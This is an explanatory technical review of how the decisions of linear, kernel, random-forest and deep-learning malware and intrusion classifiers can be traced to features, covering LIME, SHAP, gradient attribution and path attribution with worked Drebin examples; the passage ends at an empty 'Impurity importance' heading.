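# Explaining the decisions of feature-based and deep learning classifiers in malware and intrusion detection

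## What it means to trace a classifier's decision to its inputs

A security classifier is a program that scores how likely a file or a record of network traffic is to be malicious. A training procedure derives its rules from a large set of labelled examples, and the resulting model then scores new files and traffic. If the score passes a threshold, the system raises an alert or blocks the file. An analyst may then have to work out why the score was high, either to dismiss a false alarm or to check that the model responds to malicious behaviour and not to a quirk of the training examples. How well the analyst can do this depends partly on the kind of model and partly on the kind of input it receives.

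Malware detection is the task of telling harmful programs and documents from harmless ones. Static detection examines a file without running it, while dynamic detection runs the file and records what it does. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) is a public benchmark for static detection, with measurements, or features, from 1.1 million Windows programs. These include the file's size, the system functions it imports and how often each byte value occurs. Its successor, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), covers 3.2 million files in six formats, including Android apps and PDF documents, and describes each Windows program by 2,568 numbers. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products flagged it, and benign if none did on a rescan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. A model trained on these labels learns to predict antivirus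 verdicts, which is close to, but not the same as, recognising malicious files.

Network intrusion detection applies the same idea to traffic, using features such as source and destination addresses, protocol types and packet lengths. *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a port scan, in which an attacker tries many of a machine's numbered entry points to find one that responds. A port scan produces many short connections with few successful logins. An analyst who found those features at the top of an explanation would have some reason to trust the alert.

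Three families of model do most of this work. The simplest is the linear support vector machine, which gives each feature a weight and adds up:

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

Here $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$ (say, 1 if an app requests a certain permission and 0 if it does not), $w_j$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. The classifier labels the input malicious if the total is positive and benign if it is negative. Training sets the weights so that the boundary between the two classes lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Non-linear versions compare the input with stored training examples, which allows the boundary to curve, but they have no single weight for each feature.

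A random forest consists of decision trees. A tree is a sequence of questions about feature values ("does the file import more than 40 functions?"), and each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026) treats the path that an input takes through a tree as the explanation of the tree's verdict. For one small tree, that path is a sufficient explanation. A forest often has hundreds of trees, each trained on a different random sample of the examples, and the majority vote decides. In boosted trees, a related method, each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it.

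A deep network passes its input through several layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the values it receives, applies a non-linear function and passes on the result. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) describes three designs that are common in security: multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer; convolutional networks, in which each unit covers a small neighbourhood of the input; and recurrent networks, which process a sequence and retain information from earlier steps. In all three, a feature's influence spreads over many units before it reaches the score, so no single number inside the network represents that feature's contribution.

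Researchers often rank feature-based and deep learning classifiers by how easily an analyst can trace their decisions. The ranking is plainest in work on domain generation algorithms (DGAs), which some malware uses to produce masses of domain names in order to reach its operators. According to *Analyzing the Real-World Applicability of DGA Classifiers* (2020), an analyst can trace the predictions of a feature-based classifier (a support vector machine, random forest or similar model that works on measurements chosen by people) to individual features, but cannot do so for a deep network. Drichel, Faerber and Meyer (2021), in *First Step Towards EXPLAINable DGA Multiclass Classification*, more cautiously reported the ranking as a common claim. They added that a feature-based classifier works much like a black box unless its makers are transparent about how they engineered and selected the features.

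### From score to features, to file, to behaviour

Tracing a classifier's decision to its inputs involves three separate steps. The first is to find which features raised or lowered the score, and by how much. The second is to find the function call or string in the file, or the packets in the traffic, that gave those features their values. The third is to establish whether that part of the file or traffic does something malicious.

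For a linear support vector machine, feature $j$ contributes $w_jx_j$ to the score, and these contributions plus $b$ add up to the score exactly. Tracing the features back to the file can still go wrong, even when people designed the features. The EMBER code, for instance, uses a hash, a fixed scrambling rule, to assign each imported function to one of 1,024 bins based on its name. Each bin is one feature, so unrelated functions can share a feature. An analyst can work out which of a file's imports fell into the bin that mattered, but the model learned the bin's importance from every function that lands there. A byte histogram is even harder to trace because it counts how often each byte value occurs in the whole file without recording where.

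The step from file to behaviour can fail even when the other two succeed completely. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) describes a linear support vector machine trained on 10,000 benign apps from Google's official app store and 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese stores, using the features of Drebin, a well-known Android malware detector. One of the five features that counted most towards a benign verdict was the web address play.google.com, which belongs to Google's store. If an app contains this address, an analyst can read its exact contribution off the model and find the string in the code with a text search. But the model had learned where apps came from, and a link to an app store is no evidence that an app is harmless.

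The same researchers then replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 malicious ones from Google's store, so that the classifier could no longer use an app's origin to tell malicious from benign. Recall, the share of malicious apps that the classifier catches, fell from 0.964 to 0.846. Accuracy fell only from 0.994 to 0.980, because benign apps outnumbered malicious ones ten to one. An artefact is a pattern, such as app origin here, that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with malice.

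### The model and its input are two variables

"Feature-based" describes a classifier's input, while "deep" describes its model, so a classifier can be both. Among the systems that Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt are two deep networks for Android apps, a four-layer perceptron that takes the hand-made Drebin features and a convolutional network that takes raw bytecode. An analyst can more easily interpret a score driven by a permission to send text messages than one driven by the 40,000th instruction.

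Many comparisons in the field cannot separate the effect of the learning method from the effect of its inputs. Anderson and Roth found that boosted trees on the EMBER features detected malware better than MalConv, a deep network that takes a file's raw bytes. Either the learning method or the expert-chosen features could explain that result. The ranking of classifiers for generated domain names has the same weakness, because the feature-based models receive a few dozen measurements of each name and the deep networks receive its characters.

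Feature-based models can also be hard to interpret. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) quotes Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests, as calling them "A+ predictors" but saying that on interpretability "they rate an F". *A survey and taxonomy of methods interpreting random forest models* (Haddouchi and Berrado, 2024) notes that researchers regard a random forest as a black box because it has so many deep trees. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) groups tree ensembles with deep networks as models too complex to serve as their own explanation. Even a linear model can be too complex for this. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user will understand it from the weights, although every weight can be inspected.

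So the choice of model mostly determines how a score is traced to features, and the choice of input mostly determines how those features are traced to the file. Whether the decision can then be traced to behaviour depends instead on what the malicious examples in the training data happened to have in common.

### Intrinsic and post-hoc explanation

An intrinsic explanation comes directly from the model's structure, such as the weights of a linear model or the path through a decision tree. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) defines an intrinsically explainable model as one whose architecture is designed to provide explanations. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure, applied after training to a model that was not designed to be explained. Some researchers hold that security systems should use only models with intrinsic explanations. *Interpretable machine learning*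 (2019) argues more mildly that a readable model is preferable whenever it predicts reasonably well.

An intrinsic explanation describes the model exactly, but not necessarily the real relationship between the features and the outcome. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) makes this point about linear regression, where the coefficients measure a feature's real importance only if the true relationship is at least roughly linear.

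Most post-hoc methods in security produce a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number meant to show how much it contributed to one prediction. Internal explainers compute these numbers from the model's parameters, as Integrated Gradients does for neural networks and TreeSHAP does for tree-based models. Query-based explainers use only the model's outputs on altered inputs, so they work on any model. Of these, security researchers use LIME and KernelSHAP most.

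### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, rests on the idea that a complicated model may be nearly linear in the neighbourhood of a single input. Take an app with 30 features present. LIME makes a few thousand altered copies of it, each with a random selection of those features switched off, and obtains the model's score for every copy. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original app. It then fits a linear model to the scores, so that errors on nearby copies cost more than errors on remote ones. The coefficients of this small linear model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model $g$ that minimises

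$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $x$ is the original input, $f$ the model under study, $z$ an altered copy, $z'$ the list of zeros and ones that records which features the copy kept, $D$ a measure of distance and $\sigma$ the width of the neighbourhood. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises long explanations; in practice it caps the number of features that $g$ may use. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree forest took under three seconds on a laptop.

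The user has to choose the distance measure and the width, and the method provides no way to determine which choice is right. The model may also be highly nonlinear even close to $x$, in which case no linear $g$ will match it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest reporting how well $g$ fits the copies.

Their own demonstration resembles the app store case. A non-linear support vector machine classified newsgroup messages as being about atheism or Christianity, with 94% accuracy on messages outside the training set. LIME's explanation of one message gave high importance to the word "Posting", part of the message header. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of which were in the atheism class.

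### The Shapley value

The other common recipe comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payout among players who earned it together. Here the features are the players and the model's output is the payout. Let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the features in the set $S$ keep the values they have in the input and all the others vary as they do in some reference data, the baseline. Add the features one at a time, in some order, and record how much $v$ changes when feature $i$ joins. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of that change over all $n!$ possible orders, which is the form given in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016). Grouping the orders by the set of features that come before $i$ gives the usual formula:

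$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features.

Suppose, for example, that a model outputs 1 if an app both reads the contact list and sends text messages, and 0 otherwise. In the baseline, each feature is present in half the apps, independently of the other. The app being explained has both features, so its score is 1.

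With nothing known, the average output is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. It rises to 0.5 once one feature is known to be present, and to 1 once both are. If "reads contacts" is revealed first, it adds $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$. If it is revealed second, it adds $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The average of these two contributions is 0.375, and by symmetry "sends messages" also receives 0.375. The two shares sum to 0.75, which is the difference between the average output and this app's score.

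Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, use the same structure, with fever and cough as the features and a disease risk that rises from 20 to 80. They asked 34 people, not selected for any expertise, to divide the 60-point increase between the two features, and the most common answer was an equal split.

Lundberg and Lee named the method SHAP. They proved that, for a fixed treatment of missing features, it is the only additive attribution with these three properties: the contributions sum to the output (local accuracy), an absent feature contributes zero (missingness), and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes to depend on it more (consistency).

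The condition about missing features strongly affects the attributions. If each feature in the example occurs in a tenth of the baseline apps instead of half, the average output drops to 0.01 and each feature receives 0.495, although the model and the app are the same as before. Linear models are affected too. With independent features, the SHAP value of feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, where $E[x_j]$ is the feature's average in the baseline. If an app requests a permission that has a weight of 2 and that 95% of apps request, the permission therefore gets a SHAP value of 0.1, whereas reading the model directly gives 2. Both numbers are correct, but 2 is the permission's contribution to the score itself, and 0.1 is its contribution to the difference between that score and a typical app's.

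Features that occur together are also harder to assign credit to. Suppose a model's output depends on feature A alone, A is present in half of all files, and feature B is present in exactly the same files. Conditional SHAP fills in missing features with values that fit the known ones. Because B reveals whether A is present, the two features receive 0.25 each, even though the model doesn't use B. Interventional SHAP fills in missing features without regard to the known ones. It gives A the full 0.5 and B nothing, but it has to score files with only one of the two features, and no such files exist.

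In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) show that the features of Windows programs depend on one another, because packing, compilers and file layout each affect many features at once. When they added an exact copy of each of 20 features to the EMBER data, the originals lost 49.5% of their SHAP credit, although detection was as good as before. That loss may be partly justified, because they report that the trees made some use of the copies, which would entitle the copies to some of the credit. The paper's broader conclusion does not depend on this figure: SHAP describes a game whose players and baseline the analyst has chosen, and that game may have little to do with what the malware does.

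Exact computation is out of reach for most models. A classifier with the 2,568 features of EMBER2024 has $2^{2568}$ subsets to evaluate, a number with 774 digits. KernelSHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, scores a sample of subsets and fits a linear model to the results, as LIME does, but it replaces LIME's distance weights with

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

With these weights, a regression over all the subsets gives the exact Shapley values, and a regression over a sample of subsets approximates them. For ten features, each subset of one or nine features has a weight of 0.1, while each subset of five has a weight of about 0.0014. LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, whereas KernelSHAP gives copies that have lost nearly all their features as much weight as copies that have kept nearly all of them, because a feature's effect is easiest to isolate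 when it is almost the only one present or almost the only one missing. The usual form of KernelSHAP also assumes that features are independent.

### Faithfulness, stability and usefulness

A list of important features is faithful if it matches what the model computed, even if the model is wrong about the file. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. A malware analyst who sees "sends text messages" at the top of a list will tend to believe it, whether or not that feature affected the score.

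Researchers can check an explanation of a linear model against the faithful answer. They usually cannot do this for a forest or a deep network, so they test faithfulness indirectly. Warnecke and colleagues delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the model's score for its original verdict falls, a test they call descriptive accuracy. A steep fall suggests that the explanation identified features the model relied on.

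Stability is the degree to which repeated runs of an explanation method on the same file produce the same list of features. LIME and KernelSHAP use randomly altered copies of the input, so two runs can give different lists. Warnecke and colleagues measure stability as the share of the top $k$ features that two runs have in common. If six of the top ten features recur, the stability is 0.6. Other researchers use the word more broadly, for how little an explanation changes when the model or the input changes slightly. Stability is not evidence of faithfulness, because a method that returned the same ten features for every file would score 1.

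A list is useful if it helps someone do their job, and Bhusal and colleagues argue that judging this requires input from the people who use the explanations, not just numerical scores. Usefulness also depends on who is reading. A list of weights with play.google.com near the top is perfectly faithful to the linear model that produced it, and just as stable. It is very useful to the developer, who learns from it that the training data need repair, but almost useless to an analyst who has to decide by the end of the shift whether this app steals money.

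## Support vector machines for Android malware

Drebin, the Android detector whose features the app store experiment used, is an early attempt to explain every malware verdict. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) built it to run on a phone, check newly downloaded apps and show the owner which of an app's features looked malicious. They chose a linear support vector machine because few other learning methods are both fast and easy to explain.

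### What Drebin measures

An Android app consists mainly of compiled code and a manifest, a file in which the developer declares what the app needs. Drebin extracts eight sets of text strings from both without running the app. Four sets come from the manifest: the hardware the app asks for, the permissions it requests, the names of its components (its screens and background services) and the intents it listens for. An intent is a message that Android passes between programs, for example to announce that the phone has restarted. The other four come from the code: calls to functions that Android protects with a permission, the permissions those calls use, calls that are common in malware, and network addresses.

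Every distinct string is one yes/no feature. The training data produced about 545,000 of them, and any given app contains only a tiny fraction.

Arp and colleagues tested Drebin on 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious apps from 2010 to 2012, counting an app as malicious if at least two of ten antivirus scanners flagged it. They trained on two thirds of the apps, tested on the rest, and averaged over ten random splits. Drebin detected 94% of the malicious apps while flagging 1% of the benign ones. At the same false alarm rate, three earlier methods detected between 10% and 50%.

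Random splits make the task easier than it is in practice, because the training set includes apps as recent as those in the test set. Daoudi, Allix and colleagues (2021), in *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN*, retrained the detector on apps from 2017, 2018 and 2019 and found that it still worked well, with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) between 0.925 and 0.979. They also cite earlier work in which performance dropped sharply when all the training apps were older than the test apps.

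A false alarm rate of 1% is high enough for explanations to matter. In 2012 the average American smartphone had 41 apps. If all 41 are harmless and the errors are independent, about a third of phones will show at least one false alarm, and their owners will have to decide whether to believe it.

### An exact sum

Drebin's score is the weighted sum introduced earlier, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. Here is an invented app with five features present and one absent:

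| Feature | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls sendSMS | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Requests permission SEND_SMS | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Requests permission READ_PHONE_STATE | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Requests permission INTERNET | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Has a LAUNCHER entry (can start from the home screen) | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Runs system/bin/su (tries to take full control of the phone) | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
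| Constant $b$ | | | −0.7 |
| **Score** | | | **0.9** |

The score is positive, so the verdict is "malicious". If the developer deletes the call to sendSMS, the score falls by exactly 1.1, to −0.2, and the verdict changes. Deleting only the SEND_SMS permission lowers the score to 0.1, and the classifier still flags the app. Each feature's contribution is independent of what else the app contains, so breaking the score down by feature is exact.

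Drebin shows the phone's owner only part of this sum. It selects the features with the largest positive weights and inserts them into template sentences, such as one stating that the app uses a certain suspicious call. For the invented app, a list of the top three would show weights that sum to 2.4 and would leave out the LAUNCHER entry and the constant. Daoudi and colleagues object that such a list does not show how much of the score it accounts for. In their replication, malicious apps had anywhere from four to more than a hundred features with positive weights, so the top five might account for all of an app's positive weight or only a small part of it. Drebin could fix this by printing the full sum, which the model already computes.

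Their other objection, that the explanations are often inconsistent within a malware family, is weaker. They found 48 different features in the top-five lists of 142 apps from the DroidKungFu family. But a trained linear model has the same weights for every app, so the lists can differ only because the apps contain different features. Explaining the same app twice always gives the same list.

### Checking the explanations against known malware

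Arp and colleagues compared the explanations with what analysts already knew about four malware families. FakeInstaller hides in copies of popular apps and sends text messages to expensive numbers. Its top five features were the call sendSMS (1.12), the permission SEND_SMS (0.84), telephony hardware (0.57), the call sendTextMessage (0.52) and the permission READ_PHONE_STATE (0.50). For GoldDream, which collects data from the phone, the second-ranked feature was the address of the server that receives the data. For DroidKungFu, the top feature was an intent that many members of the family use to trigger their malicious service (2.02), and the second was the attempt to take full control of the phone (1.30).

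In these cases an analyst could trace the verdict from score to behaviour. The comparison is informal, though, because it covers four well-known families, averages over each family's members, and relies on the researchers' own judgement of what counts as a match. It tests the plausibility of the explanations, not their faithfulness, since a linear model's weights are faithful whether or not they match what people expect of malware.

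Most of the benign apps that Drebin flagged used text messages and sensitive data, and had few features that suggested they were benign. The explanation of such a false alarm is accurate, and a person must know what the app is for to recognise that it is harmless. Drebin also missed most of the Gappusin family, whose members mainly download other malicious apps. It often extracted features that suggested malware, including the address of the server, but too few to raise the score above the threshold.

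### What the weights leave out

Four of FakeInstaller's top five features describe the same behaviour, sending text messages. One of them, the telephony entry, appears in the manifest automatically when an app requests permission to use text messages. The four weights total 3.05, but the list presents them as separate pieces of evidence.

The split comes from the way the model is trained. As *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) explains, a support vector machine penalises large weights as well as errors. In its standard form, training minimises

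$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j^2 + C\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\ 1 - y_i f(x_i)\bigr)$$

where $y_i$ is +1 for a malicious training app and −1 for a benign one, and $C$ sets the cost of errors. Suppose two features always occur together and need a combined weight of 2. Putting it all on one of them gives a sum of squares of 4, while splitting it evenly gives 2, so training splits it. A behaviour that ten features record ends up with ten small weights and may drop out of the top five, while a behaviour that only one feature records keeps its full weight. The ranking therefore depends partly on how many ways the designers found to measure the same thing.

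A feature can also receive a large weight when it has no connection with malice at all. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a two-feature example that carries over to apps if the features are counts. Let $x_1$ be the number of places where an app sends text messages. Of these, $s$ are fraudulent, and $d$ belong to an advertising library that is equally common in malicious and harmless apps. Let $x_2$ count the library's calls alone, so that

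$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad x_1 - x_2 = s$$

A linear model with weights 1 and −1 recovers the number of fraudulent calls exactly. The library's weight is as large as that of the messages, but negative, although the library's presence does not help to tell whether an app is malicious. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, show that a suppressor's weight can be arbitrarily large, and conclude that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing how its training data arose. Their argument concerns what a feature indicates about malice. The weight still correctly describes the model's calculation, which subtracts $x_2$.

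Other negative weights, like the one on play.google.com, are artefacts. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* found a similar bias in the original Drebin data, where benign and malicious apps also tend to come from different stores. Daoudi and colleagues report another possible artefact in their 2019 data, where 97.7% of benign apps but only 17.3% of malicious ones call getSystemService, an ordinary Android function. A classifier using only this feature reached an F1 score of 0.795. One family made up 78.6% of the malicious apps that year, so the missing call may well be characteristic of that family. In the 2017 data, where the family was less dominant, 75.1% of malicious apps had the call, and the same one-feature classifier detected no malware.

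Drebin's explanations cannot show this pattern. The model gives benign apps a negative contribution for having the call, and a malicious app without it gets 0, so the call never appears on the list of reasons. SHAP would show it, because it measures each feature against a baseline. About 91% of all apps in the 2019 data have the call. If the call had a weight of −1, an app without it would get a SHAP value of $-1 \times (0 - 0.91) = 0.91$ towards "malicious".

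An app's features can also be an unreliable guide to its behaviour, because developers can freely choose component names and network addresses. These made up at least 88.9% of the features in each of Daoudi and colleagues' datasets. The researchers renamed one screen in a malicious app that Drebin had detected. The app worked as before, but Drebin now classified it as benign.

### Curved boundaries

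A linear model gives sendSMS the same weight in a chat app as in a fake game. A support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel can treat the two apps differently. It stores some of its training apps, called support vectors, and scores a new app by its similarity to each of them:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i \alpha_i y_i K(x, x_i), \qquad K(x, x_i) = e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2}$$

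Here $x_i$ is a stored training app, $y_i$ is its label (+1 or −1), $\alpha_i$ is its importance as learned in training, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. With yes/no features, the squared distance is the number of features on which the two apps differ. The score is now a sum over training apps instead of over features.

In a small example, the two features are "sends messages" and "reads contacts", and the two stored apps are a malicious one that does both and a benign one that only sends messages. With $\gamma$ and both $\alpha_i$ set to 1 and $b$ set to 0, an app that does both scores $1 - e^{-1} = 0.63$, one that only reads contacts scores $e^{-1} - e^{-2} = 0.23$, one that only sends messages scores −0.63, and one that does neither scores −0.23. Sending messages therefore raises an app's score by 0.40 if the app also reads contacts and lowers it by 0.40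 if it does not.

An explanation of such a model has to be local, that is, specific to one app. Melis, Maiorca and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection*, used gradient times input. The gradient of $f$ is the list of its slopes at the app's position, one for each feature. They multiply each slope by the feature's value, so that features the app lacks get zero, and then scale the results so that their absolute values add up to 100%:

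$$v_j = x_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}, \qquad r_j = \frac{v_j}{\sum_k |v_k|}$$

For a linear model, the slope is the weight, so $v_j$ is exactly the contribution $w_jx_j$. For an RBF model, $v_j$ is only an approximation and can miss much of a feature's effect. In the two-feature example, the app that does both gets a slope of 0.74 for "reads contacts" and 0 for "sends messages", so all the relevance goes to "reads contacts". The slope for "sends messages" is 0 because, with this kernel, the slope for a feature that the app has depends only on stored apps that lack it, and both stored apps send messages. Yet removing "sends messages" would lower the score from 0.63 to 0.23. The slope misses this drop because it describes the effect of very small changes, while a yes/no feature can only change all at once.

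Researchers have since found ways to compute exact Shapley values for these models. Mastropietro, Feldmann and Bajorath (2023), in *Calculation of exact Shapley values for explaining support vector machine models*, did so for yes/no features. Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, use the fact that the RBF kernel is a product of one factor per feature. To remove a feature, they replace its factor with 1, which assumes that the app matches every stored app on that feature. The computing time grows with the square of the number of features, and they ran the method with up to 1,000. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) explained texts with 5,000 features in 1.5 to 24 seconds each on an ordinary processor, where the 2025 method did not finish within 300 seconds.

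The calculation is exact, but its result still depends on how removing a feature is defined. In the two-feature example, Mohammadi and colleagues' method also assigns zero to "sends messages", because both stored apps have that feature. The same issue affects a comparison by Mastropietro and colleagues, who found a correlation of only 0.12 between their exact values and those of KernelSHAP on a chemical classification task. They attribute the gap to KernelSHAP's approximation. But KernelSHAP filled in missing features from 100 training examples, while their own method used no such baseline, so the two methods were partly measuring different things.

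### Three classifiers on the same features

Melis and colleagues applied gradient times input to 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps from the Drebin collection. In each of five runs, they trained a linear support vector machine, an RBF support vector machine and a random forest on 60,000 randomly chosen apps and tested them on the rest. All three models used Drebin's features, so their differences cannot come from the input.

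A random forest has no useful gradient, because its output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps. Melis and colleagues therefore trained a second RBF support vector machine as a surrogate to reproduce the forest's classifications, and used the surrogate's gradient instead.

They examined three apps in detail: a benign app that the linear model wrongly flagged, and two malicious apps, one from the SmsWatcher family that the forest missed and one from the Plankton family that both models detected. The table gives the relevance of selected features in per cent. Positive numbers point towards "malicious".

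| App | Feature | Linear model | Forest (through surrogate) | Share of benign apps with feature | Share of malicious apps with feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | SEND_SMS permission | 26.9 | 25.8 | 3.2 | 53.9 |
| Benign | LAUNCHER entry | −15.4 | −18.5 | 96.4 | 93.6 |
| Benign | READ_CONTACTS permission | −4.6 | −10.2 | 7.3 | 23.8 |
| SmsWatcher | SEND_SMS permission | 10.9 | 14.0 | 3.2 | 53.9 |
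| SmsWatcher | SMS_RECEIVED intent | 8.1 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 20.1 |
| SmsWatcher | RECEIVE_SMS permission | −4.8 | −8.0 | 2.4 | 38.4 |
| Plankton | getNetworkOperator call | 3.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 46.6 |
| Plankton | INSTALL_SHORTCUT permission | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 26.4 |

For the benign app, both models ranked the permission to send messages as the most important feature. According to Melis and colleagues, the forest classified the app correctly because it treated several other features as evidence that the app was benign. One of these was permission to read contacts, which an analyst would probably have seen as a warning sign because it is three times as common in malicious apps as in benign ones.

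For the SmsWatcher app, the RECEIVE_SMS permission counts towards "benign" in both models, even though it is about 16 times as common in malware as in benign apps. This is probably because several features record the same behaviour and their weights offset each other. In the linear model, the intent that announces an incoming message gets 8.1%, the permission to receive messages −4.8%, and a function that decodes them −3.5%. Together they come to −0.2%, so receiving messages had almost no net effect on the app's classification, but a reader who saw only the first entry would conclude that it counted towards "malware".

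The linear model detected this app largely by the names of its components. Three names, all beginning with com.rjblackbox.swl, received 9.7% each, or 29% in total. Their shares are equal because the penalty on large weights spreads weight evenly across features that always occur together. The names appear in no benign apps and in two malicious ones (0.04%). A linear support vector machine gives no weight to a feature that is absent from its training data, so at least one of those two apps must have been in the training set. Melis and colleagues call the names a signature that the model learned correctly, but the developer could remove it by renaming the three components.

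The linear model's ten most relevant features make up 88% of the total relevance for the benign app and 70% for the SmsWatcher app, but only 21% for the Plankton app. Both models detected Plankton from many small contributions, most of which a top-ten list leaves out.

To compare the models as a whole, Melis and colleagues averaged the relevances over all benign apps, all malicious apps and each of the 15 largest malware families. Requested permissions and suspicious calls stood out in malicious apps. They concluded from a visual comparison of the averages that the three classifiers learn "very similar patterns of feature relevances", but they note that averaging can hide features that matter a great deal in a few apps. The comparison is still reasonable evidence that the linear and RBF support vector machines learn similar patterns, since the method examined both models directly.

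### Does the surrogate explain the forest?

The case for the forest is much weaker. The surrogate agreed with it on more than 99% of test apps, but only 4.4% of the apps are malicious, so a program that labelled every app benign would agree with an accurate forest on about 96% of them. Each test set had 66,944 apps, of which roughly 2,960 were malicious. A disagreement rate of just under 1% allows for up to 669 disagreements. If all of them fell on malicious apps, the surrogate could contradict the forest on almost 23% of the apps whose explanations matter most. Agreement on the apps that the forest flagged would have been a better test.

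Even if the surrogate and the forest agreed on every verdict, they could rely on different features. If the forest is accurate, its verdicts are nearly the same as the original labels, so the surrogate learns from nearly the same data as the ordinary RBF model. The two also belong to the same family of models, so they will have similar gradients whatever the forest relies on. The similarity that Melis and colleagues found is therefore expected whether or not the surrogate relies on the same features as the forest. They acknowledge that the effect of the choice of surrogate still needs study.

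Two studies in chemistry compare forests and support vector machines without a surrogate. Mastropietro and colleagues trained both models on the same yes/no features of molecules and reached 92% and 93% accuracy. The exact attributions of the two models had a correlation of −0.04, which suggests that the models relied on quite different features. When the researchers explained both models with KernelSHAP instead, the correlation was 0.75. The two exact methods treat missing features differently, and one explains a probability while the other explains a score on a logarithmic scale, so the correlation of −0.04 may be due more to differences between the methods than to differences between the models.

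Siemers and Bajorath (2023), in *Differences in learning characteristics between support vector machine and random forest models*, found that the two kinds of model made almost indistinguishable predictions, but the forests relied much more heavily on features that a molecule lacked. Part of this contrast may again come from the explanation methods. If Android forests also rely on absent features, gradient times input would miss this because it gives every absent feature a relevance of zero. Exact methods for tree ensembles avoid both problems because they work on the forest itself and can assign relevance to features that an app lacks.

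## Random forests for Android malware

Explaining a random forest's score for an app doesn't require a surrogate model, because the app's path through each tree shows how the forest reached that score. Each node in a trained tree has an average output, calculated over the training apps that reached it. This average changes at each split as an app moves down the tree, and at the leaf it equals the tree's prediction. Path attribution, or the Saabas method, credits each change to the feature used in that split.

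### Credit along the path

The earlier model outputs 1 if an app both reads the contact list and sends text messages, and each feature is present in half of all apps. If its tree splits on "reads contacts" first, the average output for an app with both features rises from 0.25 at the root to 0.5 after the first split and 1 at the leaf, so "reads contacts" receives a credit of 0.25 and "sends messages" receives 0.5. A tree that splits on "sends messages" first makes the same prediction for every app, but the two credits swap. The Shapley value averages over both orders and gives each feature 0.375 for either tree.

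The imbalance grows with depth. If a model requires ten such features, path attribution gives about 0.001 to the split at the root and 0.5 to the last split before the leaf, while the Shapley value gives each feature about 0.1. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (*Explainable AI for Trees*, 2019) note that this bias would vanish in an infinite forest of fully grown random trees on yes/no features, because those trees would split on the features in every possible order. Real forests are finite, and training tends to put the most informative features near the root, where path attribution gives them the least credit in a model of this kind.

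Path attribution can even lower a feature's credit when the model relies on it more. Lundberg and colleagues showed this in 2018 with two versions of their disease example. In model A, the risk is 80 for a patient with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. Model B adds 10 points for anyone with a cough. Tree A splits on fever first, and tree B splits on cough first because cough now matters more. In the table, the first two rows explain the prediction for a patient with both symptoms. The last two measure importance over all patients, assuming the four symptom combinations are equally common.

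| Measure | Model A: fever | Model A: cough | Model B: fever | Model B: cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path attribution | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| SHAP | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
| Gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Number of splits | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Between model A and model B, cough's path attribution falls from 40 to 25, while its SHAP value rises from 30 to 35.

### Impurity importance

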